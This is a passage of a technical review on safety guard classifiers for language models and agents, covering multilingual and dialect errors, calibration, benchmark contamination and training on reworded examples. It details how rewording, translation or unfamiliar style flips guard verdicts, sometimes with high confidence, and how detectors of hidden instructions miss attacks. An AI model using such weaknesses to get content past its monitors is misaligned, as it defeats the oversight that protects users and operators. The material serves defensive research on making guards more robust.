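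Size may not be the cause, since a guard's performance in English may predict the kind of error at least as well. Three of the mid-sized guards caught every unsafe step in English but also blocked 30% to 35% of the harmless ones. A guard that blocks so readily can become less confident about an unsafe step and still block it. Most of the guards that lost recall had started with much less, as low as 41% and 54% in two cases. Two small guards, Qwen 3.5 4B and AgentDoG, caught at least 98% of unsafe steps in English and lost no recall in any language.

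A few instructions caused a large share of the flips. One Turkish request for a hotel recommendation raised TS-Guard's blocking rate from 12% to 92% over 26 steps. That instruction, one of 58, accounts for nearly a fifth of the verdicts TS-Guard changed in Turkish. Long numbered lists of tasks caused problems for several guards and in several languages. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow because there were so few instructions, and that another 58 could give noticeably different averages.

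### Script, scarcity and translation quality

The rise from French to Amharic follows the amount of data available in each language, but Amharic is also the only one of the five that doesn't use the Latin alphabet. A guard could react to the unfamiliar characters, to its lack of Amharic training data, or to both, and five languages are too few to tell which.

Swahili is a partial comparison because it is about as scarce as Amharic but uses Latin letters. The two languages changed about the same number of verdicts. The errors in Amharic leaned towards blocking harmless steps, while Swahili had two significant increases in false positives and three decreases. Scarcity may make verdicts unstable and an unfamiliar script may make guards more likely to block, but this interpretation rests on one language of each kind.

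The Swahili and Amharic translations also differed in quality. Nobody on the team read either language, so they checked the instructions by using two language models as judges and by translating the text back into English. The main judge accepted 57 of the 58 Swahili instructions on the first check, but only 51 of the Amharic ones. Four Amharic instructions needed repairs, one of them because "highest-rated" had become "highly rated". Smaller errors like this may remain, which would inflate the Amharic figure.

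### Separating the prompt from the language

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, offer a way to sort out such causes. They studied whether chat models refuse harmful requests, which is a different task from a guard's, but their statistical model would work for guards too. It comes from educational testing, where a student's chance of a right answer depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the student is a language model and a right answer is a safe reply:

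$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\bigr)$$

Here θ is the model's general safety, and δ is its relative strength or weakness in language L. For the prompt, β is its difficulty in English, γ is the difficulty that L adds to every prompt, and τ is any further difficulty specific to this prompt in L. The factor α determines how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

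Suppose α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0.5. The chance of a safe reply in English is σ(1.5), or 0.82. In a language with a γ of 0.3 and a model δ of −0.2, the chance falls to 0.73 for a prompt with no difficulty of its own (τ = 0). If the prompt has a τ of 1.5, the chance falls to 0.38. If a study reported only the drop from 0.82 to 0.38, readers would blame the language for a failure due mostly to one prompt.

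The parameters can be estimated because many models answer the same prompts in every language. If all models do worse on one prompt in Thai but not on others, the cause is probably τ. The estimates are still ambiguous, because adding 0.3 to a language's γ and subtracting 0.3 from every τ in that language leaves all the predictions unchanged. Zhang, Patel and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that seemed to behave alike in all languages and held their τ close to zero. For the other prompts, they assumed that most values of τ are small. In simulations, this choice of prompts worked well when some prompts were harder outside English and others were easier. When half were harder and none were easier, 60% of the chosen prompts were wrong, which is worse than picking at random. Values can also be shifted between γ and the δ of all models together, so distinguishing a hard language from models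 that are all weak in it also depends on assumptions.

The data came from 315 prompts in ten languages, which 61 configurations of 16 chat models answered ten times each. English had the highest rate of unsafe replies in 22 of the 61 configurations, so less common languages were not uniformly less safe. The 22 included all the configurations of Grok and DeepSeek, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The Grok models gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. The configurations are mostly the same models at different sampling settings, but English also had the highest rate for 6 of the 16 models at standard settings, and for 22 of 53 configurations on a second set of prompts.

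A prompt's language alone barely predicted whether a reply would be safe, with an AUROC of 0.53. The full model reached 0.94, or 0.89 without τ. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. The number of tokens a translation needed, relative to English, was essentially unrelated to τ, which is evidence against the idea that splitting words into more pieces causes these failures.

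Bad translations did contribute to some of the largest gaps. A single prompt about car theft accounts for seven of the top fifteen. A Bengali speaker found that its translation had lost the criminal meaning, so models were not wrong to answer it. Zhang, Patel and colleagues also report that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes such as theft, but at least 7 of the 18 theft entries in the top hundred come from this one prompt, which weakens the pattern. Speakers judged that 12 of 30 prompts with large gaps and perfect translations involved an idea or framing that didn't carry over to their culture.

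Another limit is that the dataset was meant to contain only harmful prompts, so a refusal always counts as safe. If Grok refuses more in Bengali, it may be better at detecting harm in Bengali, or it may be more likely to refuse any prompt in that language. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing harmless prompts in the same languages.

### Why unfamiliar wording can raise the score

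Unfamiliar wording can make a classifier flag harmless texts as well as miss harmful ones, because it removes evidence that a harmless text is harmless. The word-counting classifier described earlier gives a text full of unknown words a score of 0.5 only because half of its training texts were unsafe. If 70% had been unsafe and nobody had corrected for it, the score would be 0.7. A harmless message that would score 0.05 in familiar words can therefore score above the threshold even if none of its words suggest harm.

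Dialect wording can also raise the unsafe score by itself. If a dialect word occurs 60 times in unsafe training texts and 10 times in safe ones, it adds 1.7 to the logit difference, even if its speakers use it just as often in harmless talk. A harmless message that would otherwise score 0.18 then scores 0.55. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises the unsafe score. Its developers designed the guard's multilingual training data to break this link. False alarms on such text became rarer but are still the main kind of multilingual error.

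Demirkiran and Ernstberger's results suggest a third route, in which some guards may treat a foreign-language request itself as suspicious when they have no English version to check it against. In several guards that blocked more harmless steps after translation, the increase was larger where nothing in the agent's record repeated the request. For AgentDoG, the effect of translation exceeded that of the placebo by 7.2 points on those steps and by 2.4 on the others.

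A rise is not inevitable. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on prompts that native speakers had checked, in ten African languages including Amharic and Swahili. Llama Guard models and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the other guards tended to flag harmless ones. Since all of them judged the same prompts, which error is more common must depend on the guard as well as the language. Closed commercial models made far fewer errors of both kinds. *SingGuard* (2026) also found that Llama Guard 3 missed many harmful prompts, with a recall of only 0.58 on one multilingual set and 0.29 on another, although over 95% of its flags were correct.

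### African American English in older classifiers

The best evidence that a dialect can raise scores comes from older classifiers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) brings this research together. Two of the main measurements in that research date from 2019 and used tweets and classifiers much simpler than today's guard models, so their figures are not estimates of current error rates.

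In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained word-based classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by people whose language resembled African American English and by people whose language resembled that of white Americans. One classifier labelled 17.3% of the first group offensive and 6.5% of the second. Among tweets that shared a particular offensive keyword, the gap mostly persisted but was usually smaller, and in a few comparisons it reversed. The test tweets had no labels for abuse, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in what people wrote.

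Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* by counting errors on labelled tweets. Their classifier flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%). This is probably because most of the African American English tweets in the dataset were labelled offensive, so a classifier that nearly always gave that label was usually right. Auditors who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier favoured African American English.

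Much of the bias came from how researchers had collected the data. They searched for tweets containing terms from a hate speech list. Davidson and colleagues explain that this brought in too much African American English, because its speakers used some of the terms more often than other people did. As a result, 77% of the tweets in the collection Sap and colleagues used for this classifier were labeled "offensive".

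The labels were also partly at fault. Sap and colleagues asked people whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Without further information, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". When the instructions named the tweet's likely dialect, the share fell to 33.1%. Some tweets in the original data were therefore probably wrongly labeled offensive. The error rate of 46.3% leaves those out because it counts only tweets that annotators had called inoffensive.

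Newer models still handle African American English differently from standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters tended to switch to standard English when continuing text in the dialect. This tendency concerns style and doesn't show that a current guard would give such text a higher unsafe score.

### False alarms and missed harm together

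Sabadin and colleagues argue that false alarms and missed harm both happen because classifiers respond to how a message looks instead of what it does. They tested five systems in eleven languages on two kinds of text: hateful statements without slurs or insults, and harmless statements that resemble hate, such as replies that quote an abusive remark to object to it. The table gives results for two guard models in four of the languages, where an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

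| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged (%) | Hate missed (%) | AUROC | PolyGuard: harmless flagged (%) | Hate missed (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26 | 9 | 0.84 | 61 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Dutch | 25 | 10 | 0.84 | 59 | 2 | 0.85 |
| Arabic | 29 | 63 | 0.59 | 69 | 16 | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20 | 77 | 0.54 | 57 | 40 | 0.54 |

PolyGuard flagged more harmless texts in Arabic than in any other language and missed more hate there than in any language except Hindi. Both guards had their lowest false-positive rates in Hindi but also missed the most hate there, so false-positive rates alone would make their worst language look like their best. Increasing Qwen3Guard from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised its average AUROC from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine languages but hardly changed it in Arabic and Hindi.

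Developers built these guards to judge requests to a language model, so hate speech tests fall outside their intended task. Comparing the best and worst languages also exaggerates differences when samples are small. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that ten languages with 100 texts each and the same true error rate of 10% would show a gap of about 9 points between the best and worst by chance. The gaps in missed hate speech were much larger than chance would produce, but the gaps in false alarms for the two larger guards were not.

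Sabadin and colleagues found that existing systems fall short of native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. Some of that shortfall could be due to a poor grasp of Arabic rather than a reliance on surface form. The researchers hypothesise that a classifier that recognised harmful behaviour, such as asking a child to keep a secret, would tell harmful texts from harmless look-alikes about as well as a native speaker in every language, and that its performance would vary less between languages. They did not test such a classifier, and the necessary test sets don't yet exist for grooming, coercion or scams. All three disclose ties to a company that develops behavioural detection.

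Whatever the cause, moving a single threshold can't fix both kinds of error. Suppose a guard gives these scores to 100 harmless and 100 unsafe messages in one dialect.

| Unsafe score | Harmless messages | Unsafe messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 45 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the guard flags 30 harmless messages and misses 25 unsafe ones. Raising the threshold to 0.8 cuts the false alarms to 10 but increases the misses to 55. Lowering it to 0.3 cuts the misses to 10 but increases the false alarms to 60. Raising the threshold can only remove flags and lowering it can only add them, so neither change can reduce both errors.

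If the dialect raised every score by the same amount, a higher threshold for that dialect alone would correct for it. Applying that threshold to everyone would let through more unsafe messages from other speakers. No threshold can fix PolyGuard's poor performance on Arabic, where an AUROC of 0.59 shows that its scores barely separate unsafe texts from harmless ones.

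## Whether confidence falls when the classifier is wrong

A guard that misjudges a text in an unfamiliar dialect or style does less damage if its confidence also drops, because the operator can then have a person check the text. Suppose a guard with a threshold of 0.5 gives an unsafe request a score of 0.95, and someone rewords the request. The score may stay near 0.95. It may fall to 0.45, which gives a wrong verdict but is close enough to the threshold to show that the guard is unsure. Or it may fall to 0.05, in which case the guard is wrong and as confident as before. All three outcomes occur. Most calibration studies are only indirect evidence about rewording, because they compare whole datasets, which differ in topic, source and share of unsafe texts as well as in wording.

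### Confidence far from the training data

One might expect a classifier to return something near 0.5 for a text unlike any it learned from, but nothing in the softmax guarantees that. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common kind of network does the opposite. A ReLU network replaces negative numbers with zero between its layers. This divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and the network computes a linear function within each one. If we multiply an input x by a growing number α, the result eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on the logit difference is

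$$d(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v \cdot x) + c$$

where v and c are fixed for that region. For almost every x, the product v·x is not zero, so d grows without limit in one direction or the other and confidence approaches 1. If v·x is 0.3 and c is −1, confidence is 0.88 at α = 10, 0.993 at α = 20 and 0.99998 at α = 40.

The softmax alone does not cause high confidence on inputs far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from stored training examples. When an input is far from all of these examples, every logit is close to zero, so the labels get nearly equal probabilities.

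The ReLU proof doesn't apply directly to language models because it requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that even images don't meet this condition, since pixel values have a maximum. Text doesn't either, because no rewording can multiply a token's embedding by 40. Language models also rescale their activations to a standard size at many points. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks, one such rescaling keeps the expected output bounded, however far the input is from the training data.

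A bounded output can still be very confident. If the logit difference is capped at 10, confidence can reach 0.99995. In small experiments by Ziomek and colleagues, the outputs of networks with the rescaling step levelled off outside the training data, but that level need not be near zero.

For language models, overlap is a more plausible cause of confident errors than runaway growth in confidence. An unfamiliar text may produce final-layer activations much like those of a familiar one and so get a similar score. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) cites earlier work that found such overlap to matter more than growing confidence. If a guard represents a threat in archaic English much as it represents a scene from a play, and it confidently labels the scene "safe", it will do the same with the threat.

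Low confidence still helps somewhat to identify unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports that confidence separated unfamiliar inputs from training data with an AUROC of 0.84, even on a dataset where the classifier had good reason to be unsure about many of its training examples.

### Older guards on public datasets

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine older guard models on twelve public datasets. All nine could classify replies, and six could also classify requests. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard assigned a confidence above 90% to most of their classifications. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for requests, in percent, over seven datasets.

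| Guard | Average | Best dataset | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 4.4 | 33.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 7.6 | 33.4 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0 | 8.2 | 59.4 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7 | 8.0 | 50.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 12.2 | 34.7 |
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 9.0 | 68.1 |

The guard MD-Judge had the lowest average for replies, at 11.4%. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards with temperature scaling or contextual calibration helped some guards but left large errors.

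The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of guard. Llama Guard's worst result, an ECE of 68.1%, came from a set of harmful requests. If it was overconfident at every level of confidence, it recognised at most 32% of them, with an average confidence of at least 0.68.

A high ECE can also come from too little confidence. Liu and colleagues tested the guards on requests that attack programs had altered, which look very different from what users normally type. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on these requests (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and the share of flags that are correct), but its ECE was 34.9%, which Liu and colleagues present as a reason to distrust its predictions. However, that F1 means at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If both figures describe the same verdicts, at least 21.5 of the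 34.9 points must come from underconfidence. An operator who sent WildGuard's least confident verdicts to a reviewer would have sent many correct ones.

Liu and colleagues also compared ten chat models' replies to such requests, which is closer to a change of style. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on replies from Qwen and 37.3% on replies from Koala. Style is only one possible cause of this difference, because chat models also differ in how often they comply with harmful requests, and splitting one dataset ten ways leaves fewer replies for each estimate.

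### A request with almost nothing in it

Liu and colleagues gave the guards two requests, first a single space and then the word "unsafe", to see how much a single token matters. The first two columns of figures show the probability of "safe" in percent. The last column, calculated from them, shows how far the word moved the logit difference towards "unsafe".

| Guard | One space | The word "unsafe" | Change in logit difference |
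|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 99.5 | 92.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9 | 83.5 | 2.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5 | 53.1 | 2.1 |
| Llama Guard | 75.5 | 18.2 | 2.6 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 53.1 | 16.5 | 1.7 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 29.4 | 9.5 | 1.4 |

A blank request is harmless, so "safe" is the right answer. But the first column also shows each guard's default score when it has no evidence, which for most of them is well away from 50%. If unusual wording leaves a guard without usable evidence, its score may move towards this default. WildGuard and Llama Guard 2 would then confidently answer "safe". This is an inference, because even a very odd sentence gives a guard more information than a space does.

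The word "unsafe" isn't a harmful request by itself, but it flipped the verdicts of Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard-Permissive. It moved WildGuard's logit difference slightly more than Llama Guard's, but WildGuard's confidence started so close to 100% that it changed little.

### Scoring the text under each label

Lek and colleagues compared newer guards with their own, LLaDA-Guard, which scores how probable the text is under each label instead of predicting a label word. To estimate this, it hides a random 15% of the tokens, three times for each label, and scales the results up to the whole text. The logit difference is approximately

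$$d \approx \sum_i \ln \frac{p(x_i \mid \text{context, unsafe})}{p(x_i \mid \text{context, safe})}$$

where x_i is the i-th token. A rare word that is equally improbable under both labels adds nothing. Suppose each of ten tokens is 1.35 times as probable under "unsafe", so that each adds 0.3. Then d is 3 and the score is 0.95. If a rewording replaces seven of them with words that are equally probable under both labels, d falls to 0.9 and the score to 0.71. Confidence has dropped because evidence has disappeared, which is what an operator would want.

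A guard trained to predict a label word can rely on a surface cue instead of weighing every token. Lek and colleagues revealed test prompts to several guards a tenth at a time, from left to right. The conventional guards' unsafe scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when one suspicious phrase appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's score rose more gradually.

When a model adds up evidence from every token, small errors can add up too. If its estimates lean towards "safe" by 0.03 per token, the error in the logit difference reaches 6 over a text of 200 tokens, which is enough to produce a confident mistake.

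The table gives average results on seven datasets that Lek and colleagues used only for testing. The last column is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the guard gave to the correct label. Confident errors raise it sharply, because −ln p is 0.7 when p is 0.5 but 6.9 when p is 0.001.

| Guard | ECE (%) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.75 | 0.33 |
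| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.51 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.91 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.81 | 0.35 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.63 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.74 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.84 | 0.48 |

NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log-likelihood is more than three times as bad, so it must have made far more errors at extreme confidence. Lek and colleagues also counted how often each guard was wrong with over 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard had one of the lowest rates, and Qwen3Guard's was substantially higher.

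LLaDA-Guard's lead is less decisive than the averages suggest. It had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets and came first overall because it avoided very bad results. On one moderation dataset, its ECE was 16.0%, compared with 7.1% for Llama Guard 3. When Lek and colleagues made the same trained model predict the label word directly, its average F1 dropped by about 4 points. They didn't report that version's calibration, so LLaDA-Guard's better calibration could come from the underlying model or the training data rather than the scoring method.

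Details of the set-up evidently have a large effect on measured ECE. Liu and colleagues' study and this one share several guards and datasets, and the newer figures for the same guard on the same data are often about half the older ones. WildGuard's ECE on the BeaverTails replies, for example, is 23.2% in the older study and 12.7% in the newer one. The drop from 14.4% in Liu and colleagues' study to 8.75% in this one therefore shouldn't be read as progress.

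A second model does not solve the problem either. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to estimate whether a guard's verdict was correct, but the best of them still had an average ECE of about 21% on datasets left out of training.

### Public prompts and new prompts

Guards may look more reliable in published tests than they are in use. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 new. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

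The mix of prompts can explain part of such a gap. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones were, so a guard that rarely flags anything will do worse on the new set even if its recall is the same. Young's published totals are enough to estimate recall roughly on each set. The ranges account for not knowing how many of the 10 harmless new prompts each guard got right.

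| Guard | Accuracy, public (%) | Accuracy, new (%) | Recall, public (%) | Recall, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 83–85 | 37–44 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |

Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, but its recall was about the same on both sets, so the mix of prompts explains its whole accuracy gap. The mix explains almost none of the gap for Qwen3Guard.

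Contamination could explain the rest, if the public prompts or close copies of them were in the training data of the guards that did best on them. A guard that never saw the test prompts could also have overfitted to patterns common in public datasets, such as openly harmful vocabulary. Or the new prompts may be harder. Young wrote them to be less explicit, so even a guard that had never seen any public dataset could fail on them. Some of their labels are also debatable. One of Young's example prompts is a question about what protects an organisation against social engineering, which many people would consider reasonable.

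These explanations predict different results in a test that Young didn't run. If Qwen3Guard had memorised public prompts, careful paraphrases of them should lower its recall sharply. If it had learned only their general style, plain paraphrases should barely lower its recall, and it should easily catch new prompts in the same blunt style. If the new prompts were harder, guards with no access to public data should also fail on them. The smaller Granite Guardian had nearly equal recall on both sets, which is some evidence against difficulty as the full explanation, but it caught only half of the blunt prompts, so it may be responding to something other than harm. Young acknowledges that the data can't prove contamination and puts the margin of error for the new prompts at about 8 points.

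Young recorded verdicts but not probabilities, so the study doesn't show whether Qwen3Guard was confident when it was wrong. If its average confidence on the new prompts had stayed at 90%, it would have been overconfident by 56 percentage points.

### Changes of wording alone

Comparing versions of the same text gives better evidence, though the best data come from general language models rather than safety classifiers. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six such models 3,360 French test questions in three versions: the original, one with a few misspelled words, and one with about twice as many. The errors were missing apostrophes, missing accents or typing slips. The tasks included rating reviews and judging which of two actions was moral.

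The heavier misspelling lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. ECE changed by less than 1 point in every model, rising in some and falling in others. The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, was badly calibrated, with an ECE of about 24% whether the spelling was right or wrong. Switching to another dataset can change a guard's ECE by 20 points or more, so much of the miscalibration in studies of distribution shift may have little to do with wording.

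Misspellings turned correct answers into wrong ones mostly when the model was already undecided, in the quarter of questions where its two most probable answers had been closest in probability. Although the average stayed stable, the answers to which Qwen3 14B gave about 46% confidence were right 51% of the time with the original spelling and 34% of the time with the heavier misspelling.

*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports a similar warning signal in models that answer questions about medical images. Entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly over the answers, predicted with an AUROC of 0.82 which answers would flip when the question was paraphrased. Of all answers, 8.6% were wrong and 12.1% flipped. Among the four-fifths with the lowest entropy, 3.3% were wrong and 5.7% flipped. By these figures, the fifth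 with the highest entropy contained about 70% of the errors and 60% of the flips.

With small guard models, confidence is a less reliable warning of error. Pinneri and Louizos found that rewording flipped the verdict even on some replies that a guard had confidently called unsafe, although there may have been few such replies. The verdict after a flip can also be confident. In one of their examples, Llama Guard 3 gave a demeaning statement about people with mental disabilities a 0.26 probability of being safe, and 0.94 after it was rewritten as a Shakespearean question. The model's confidence in its verdict therefore rose from 0.74 (unsafe) to 0.94 (safe), although the new verdict looks wrong unless asking the question is much less harmful than making the statement.

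### When low confidence is a sign of doubt

A low unsafe score is a confident verdict of "safe", so only a score near 0.5 indicates doubt. Such a score is a reasonable warning that different wording might have changed the verdict, as the French and medical results suggest. It doesn't show the cause of the doubt, since a request that the policy hardly covers and a plainly harmful request in words the guard barely learned can both score 0.45. WildGuard's results on altered requests also suggest that many uncertain verdicts are correct.

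High confidence is harder to interpret when the wording is unfamiliar. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports that three detectors of hidden instructions had an average confidence in "safe" of at least 0.99 on the attacks they missed, under every shift tested.

An operator has to measure whether a guard's confidence can be trusted for a particular dialect or style, using labelled texts of that kind and counting safe and unsafe verdicts separately. Suppose reviewers check 200 "safe" verdicts on messages in one dialect, all with a confidence of about 0.95, and find that 30 of the messages are unsafe. A calibrated guard would have missed about 10. The error rate for such verdicts is about 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 20%, so for that dialect the operator should not use the 5% error rate implied by the guard's confidence.

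## Training on reworded examples

An operator who finds that a guard misclassifies texts in a certain style can train it further on texts in that style. Developers usually produce these texts by rewording existing examples, and can use them in two ways. In augmentation, each rewording becomes another training example with the original's label. In consistency training, the guard learns to give all versions of a text the same score, whatever that score is. Both methods can make verdicts more consistent, but consistency training can push all of a guard's scores in one direction, and augmentation that covers only unsafe texts can train the guard to classify the new style itself as unsafe.

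### Two losses

Suppose a text has n versions, x₁ to xₙ, and the correct label is y. Augmentation minimises the average negative log-probability of that label:

$$L_{\text{aug}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y \mid x_i)$$

Consistency training needs no label. In the form that Pinneri and Louizos use, it minimises the average distance between each version's score and a common target, which it calculates from the scores themselves:

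$$L_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| p_i - \hat{p} \right|$$

The table gives both losses for three versions of an unsafe text, with the median score as the target.

| Unsafe scores | Augmentation loss | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 |

The guard in the last row is consistently wrong. Augmentation penalises this heavily. Consistency training doesn't penalise it, but can use any amount of unlabelled text. Both methods assume that the rewordings keep the original meaning. If a rewording changes the meaning, augmentation may give it the wrong label, and consistency training trains the guard to give the same score to two texts that should get different ones.

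### Augmentation in a released guard

In *AprielGuard*, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) describe an 8-billion-parameter guard released by the software company ServiceNow. They trained it on about 328,000 synthetic examples, which they varied by adding typing errors and other character noise, replacing words and changing the word order. It had an F1 of 0.88 across eleven public safety benchmarks, about the same as Qwen3Guard 8B. But they didn't report results for a version trained without the altered texts or measure how often rewording an English text changed the guard's verdict, so we can't tell from their results how much altering the examples helped.

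Studies in other fields have isolated the effect of training on reworded examples. *RetiJev* (2026) compares two small language models that grade eye disease from written notes. The first was trained only on standard notes, and the second was also trained on one paraphrase of each case. Both were more than 99% accurate on standard notes. On paraphrased notes, the first model's accuracy fell to 83.0%, while the second's was 99.5%. When the notes were paraphrased by a different model, one not used to produce the training data, accuracy fell to 78.1% for the first and 97.4% for the second.

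The second model also saw more text, so some of its advantage could come from extra training. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with a robot-control model that had learned ten tasks, each from a single fixed instruction. Paraphrasing the instruction lowered the model's success rate by 38 points. After further training on paraphrased instructions, a new paraphrase raised it by 2 points. A comparison model that got the same further training with the original instructions still lost 32 points, so the paraphrases account for most of the improvement.

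A model can also become unaffected by rewording because it ignores the instruction, as Gemini 3.8 Flash apparently did when it judged agents' actions. Li and colleagues tested for this by giving the robot the instruction for a different task. They found that the trained model relied on its instructions as much as it had before training.

Both models had been trained on extremely uniform text, so a typical guard would probably gain less from this training. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests, English rewording hardly affected most guards, which leaves less for such training to correct.

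### Training for consistent scores

Pinneri and Louizos applied consistency training to the six guards whose flip rates they had measured. They built paraphrase sets as they had for their tests and chose which to train on partly by how much the guard's scores varied. The scores below are again probabilities of "safe".

To find a target for each set, they first convert every probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the logit difference with its sign reversed. They then check whether a few paraphrases score very differently from the rest, using a skewness measure based on quartiles:

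$$B = \frac{Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile of the log-odds. B lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the scores above the median are more spread out than those below it. The target is the 25th percentile if B is clearly positive, meaning that a few paraphrases look much safer than the others, and the 75th percentile if B is clearly negative. For roughly symmetric sets, the target is the 40th percentile, which is slightly on the unsafe side of the median.

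Suppose a guard gives five paraphrases of a reply the scores 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. The log-odds are −1.39, −0.85, −0.41, 2.20 and 2.94. With five values, the quartiles are the second, third and fourth, so B is (2.20 − 0.85 + 0.81) / (2.20 + 0.85), or 0.71. The set is strongly skewed towards "safe", and the target is the 25th percentile, 0.30. The loss is the average distance of the scores from the target, (0.10 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.65) / 5, or 0.29. Most of the loss comes from the two high scores, so training mainly lowers those.

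Pinneri and Louizos left the guard's original weights unchanged and trained a small adapter using LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. In the larger guards, the adapter had rank 1, so each product was one column multiplied by one row. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns then requires training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### Why the mean is a bad target

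The mean of the five scores is 0.55. Training the guard toward that mean would teach it to classify the reply as safe, even though it had classified three of the five paraphrases as unsafe.

Using the mean as the target also tends to raise scores in general. The loss pulls every score towards the target equally hard, but the effect on the log-odds depends on the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. The three scores below 0.55 have slopes of 0.16, 0.21 and 0.24, and the two above it have slopes of 0.09 and 0.05. The table adds up these slopes for each possible target, holding the target fixed during the update.

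| Target | Value | Total pull towards "safe" | Total pull towards "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Median | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Skewness rule | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

Training on a set in which most scores are near 1 and a few are lower also pushes the guard towards "safe", because the low scores have steeper slopes than the high ones. The guard uses one small adapter for every text, so training on many such sets can raise all of its scores. A guard that rates everything safe has a flip rate of zero because its verdict never changes.

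Pinneri and Louizos observed roughly this. Mean targets gave very low flip rates, but some guards no longer rated any reply as confidently unsafe. Mean targets also lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of human-labeled replies, by an average of 0.7% of its starting value in the larger guards and 1.3% in the smaller ones. Median targets lowered it by 0.6% and 1.5%, respectively, while the skewness rule raised it by 2.8% and 2.4%.

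Pinneri and Louizos's rule can be less cautious than taking the mean, although they call it conservative. If the five scores were 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, B would be −0.71 and the target 0.70, whereas the mean would be 0.45. Because the rule follows the majority of the paraphrases, a guard that had recognised real harm only in the two low-scoring ones would learn to overlook that harm.

### Flip rates before and after

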